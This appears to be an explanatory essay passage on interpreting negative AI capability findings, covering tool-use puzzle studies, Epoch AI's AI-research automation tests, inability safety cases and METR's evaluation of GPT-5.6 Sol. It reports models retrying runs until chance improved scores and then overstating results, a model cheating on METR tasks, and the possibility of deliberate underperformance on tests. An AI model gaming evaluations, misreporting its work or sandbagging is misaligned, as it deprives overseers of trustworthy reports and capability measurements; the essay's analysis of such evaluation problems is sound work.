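Shojaee and colleagues banned tools to study how models reason, and compared the ban to a teacher making students integrate by hand. The ban is fair if the conclusion is also about models without tools. But they added that a model which cannot reliably follow a sequence of steps can hardly be expected to write complex code.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*. Their puzzle has a hidden formula made of many small terms. The model sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and has to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. It works out what the known terms contribute to each row, cancels that out, and looks for the term that explains what is left. With 127 known terms, this takes about 2,000 small calculations.

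| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors cut off four of the six failed attempts in GPT-5.6 Sol's last column. The models could not do the long calculation themselves, but they nearly always wrote a program that could. So, at least on this puzzle, they could write the code without being able to carry out every step.

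The improvement came from running the code. In a further test on two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues left a working program in the conversation but did not let the models run it on the next problem. Accuracy fell below 1%, even with three chances to revise. The conclusion that these models cannot do this calculation was therefore sound for models working alone, but wrong for the products most people use, which can run code.

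### What a sound negative finding looks like

A negative finding is useful if it names the systems, gives the date, describes the effort and compares the result with what people can do. Epoch AI's October 2026 test of whether AI can invent a way to train AI does all four. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or one processor running for four months. Each model had to devise a new method for the later stages of a model's training that would beat a strong existing one. The human comparison was a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

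GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Most of its method seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that overstated their results. Owen and Bye found this by checking the work rather than relying on the models' accounts.

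They also tested whether the models would succeed if they knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method, but still fell short of it. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's text. These results make it more convincing that the models could not do the whole project. The negative finding is weaker evidence that the models lack ideas, because a model that cannot make a known method work would also fail with a good new idea of its own.

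The finding also covers only one research problem, and under the formula a single long project is closer to one attempt than to many. The human work used for comparison was a paper that had succeeded. Nobody knows how many human teams with the same budget would have found something as good, and many would probably have found nothing. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. One problem cannot support a claim that broad, but they call the results early and plan to repeat the test.

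Other work from the same year supports them. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. These researchers knew the problems better than anyone, though they were also comparing the agents' answers with their own. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

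A negative finding can be more informative when the failures follow a pattern. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 15 small mazes that had no switch to open a gate, and none of the 35 that had one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved seven, also all without a switch. The researchers think that both models treated the unfamiliar switch as a familiar object. If so, a sentence explaining the switch might change the result, and anyone who wants to claim that these models cannot solve such mazes should try that first.

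Negative findings also go out of date. Epoch AI tests whether models learn from practice by having them play a complicated board game ten times. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Until these three models came out, it was fair to conclude from this test that models do not get much better with practice.

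### Calling a system safe because it cannot do harm

Someone who wrongly bets that AI cannot do something loses a few hundred dollars. The same mistake can do far more damage when a company or regulator decides a model is safe to release because it cannot help with, say, a serious cyberattack. Such a decision relies on an inability argument, which *Safety Cases* (2024) defines as the claim that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

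Every step of the argument must hold. A team of specialists works out how users or the system itself might cause serious harm, then designs safer substitute tasks that a system would have to manage to cause harm in those ways. The developer trains the system further on these tasks, and it still fails. The developer also needs reason to think that this training would have brought out the ability if it existed, that later changes will not add it, and that the specialists are about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who will use the system.

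In the formula, the extra training raises *d* and the variety of plans raises the number of independent attempts. A short list of questions that a model refuses to answer raises neither, because the model may be able to do what it refuses to do by default. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an argument of this kind for a current system and warns that it may not be sufficient. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) develops one for cyberattacks. Even a well-designed test could miss an ability if a system underperforms on purpose.

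Evaluators now ask developers for more than ordinary access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) received a version without the usual guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to setting up the software around it. This access makes a failed attempt more informative. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

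METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested. According to R&D World, the time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400, if it left those attempts out. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon cannot support it, so readers need to know what else METR relied on.

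McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting a model's ability against its computing budget instead of reporting a single score. On their 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A failure at that limit would be weak evidence that an attacker with ten times as many tokens would also fail. In a longer simulated attack with 32 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level well before its budget ran out. A flat curve like this is much better evidence of inability than a low score, though better software around it could still improve the model's results.

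The decision to release a model is hardest to reverse when the developer publishes its weights, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model and keep testing it for years. The specialists who tested it may have made a few dozen good attempts to find an ability, but the public will eventually make thousands and may find one the specialists missed.
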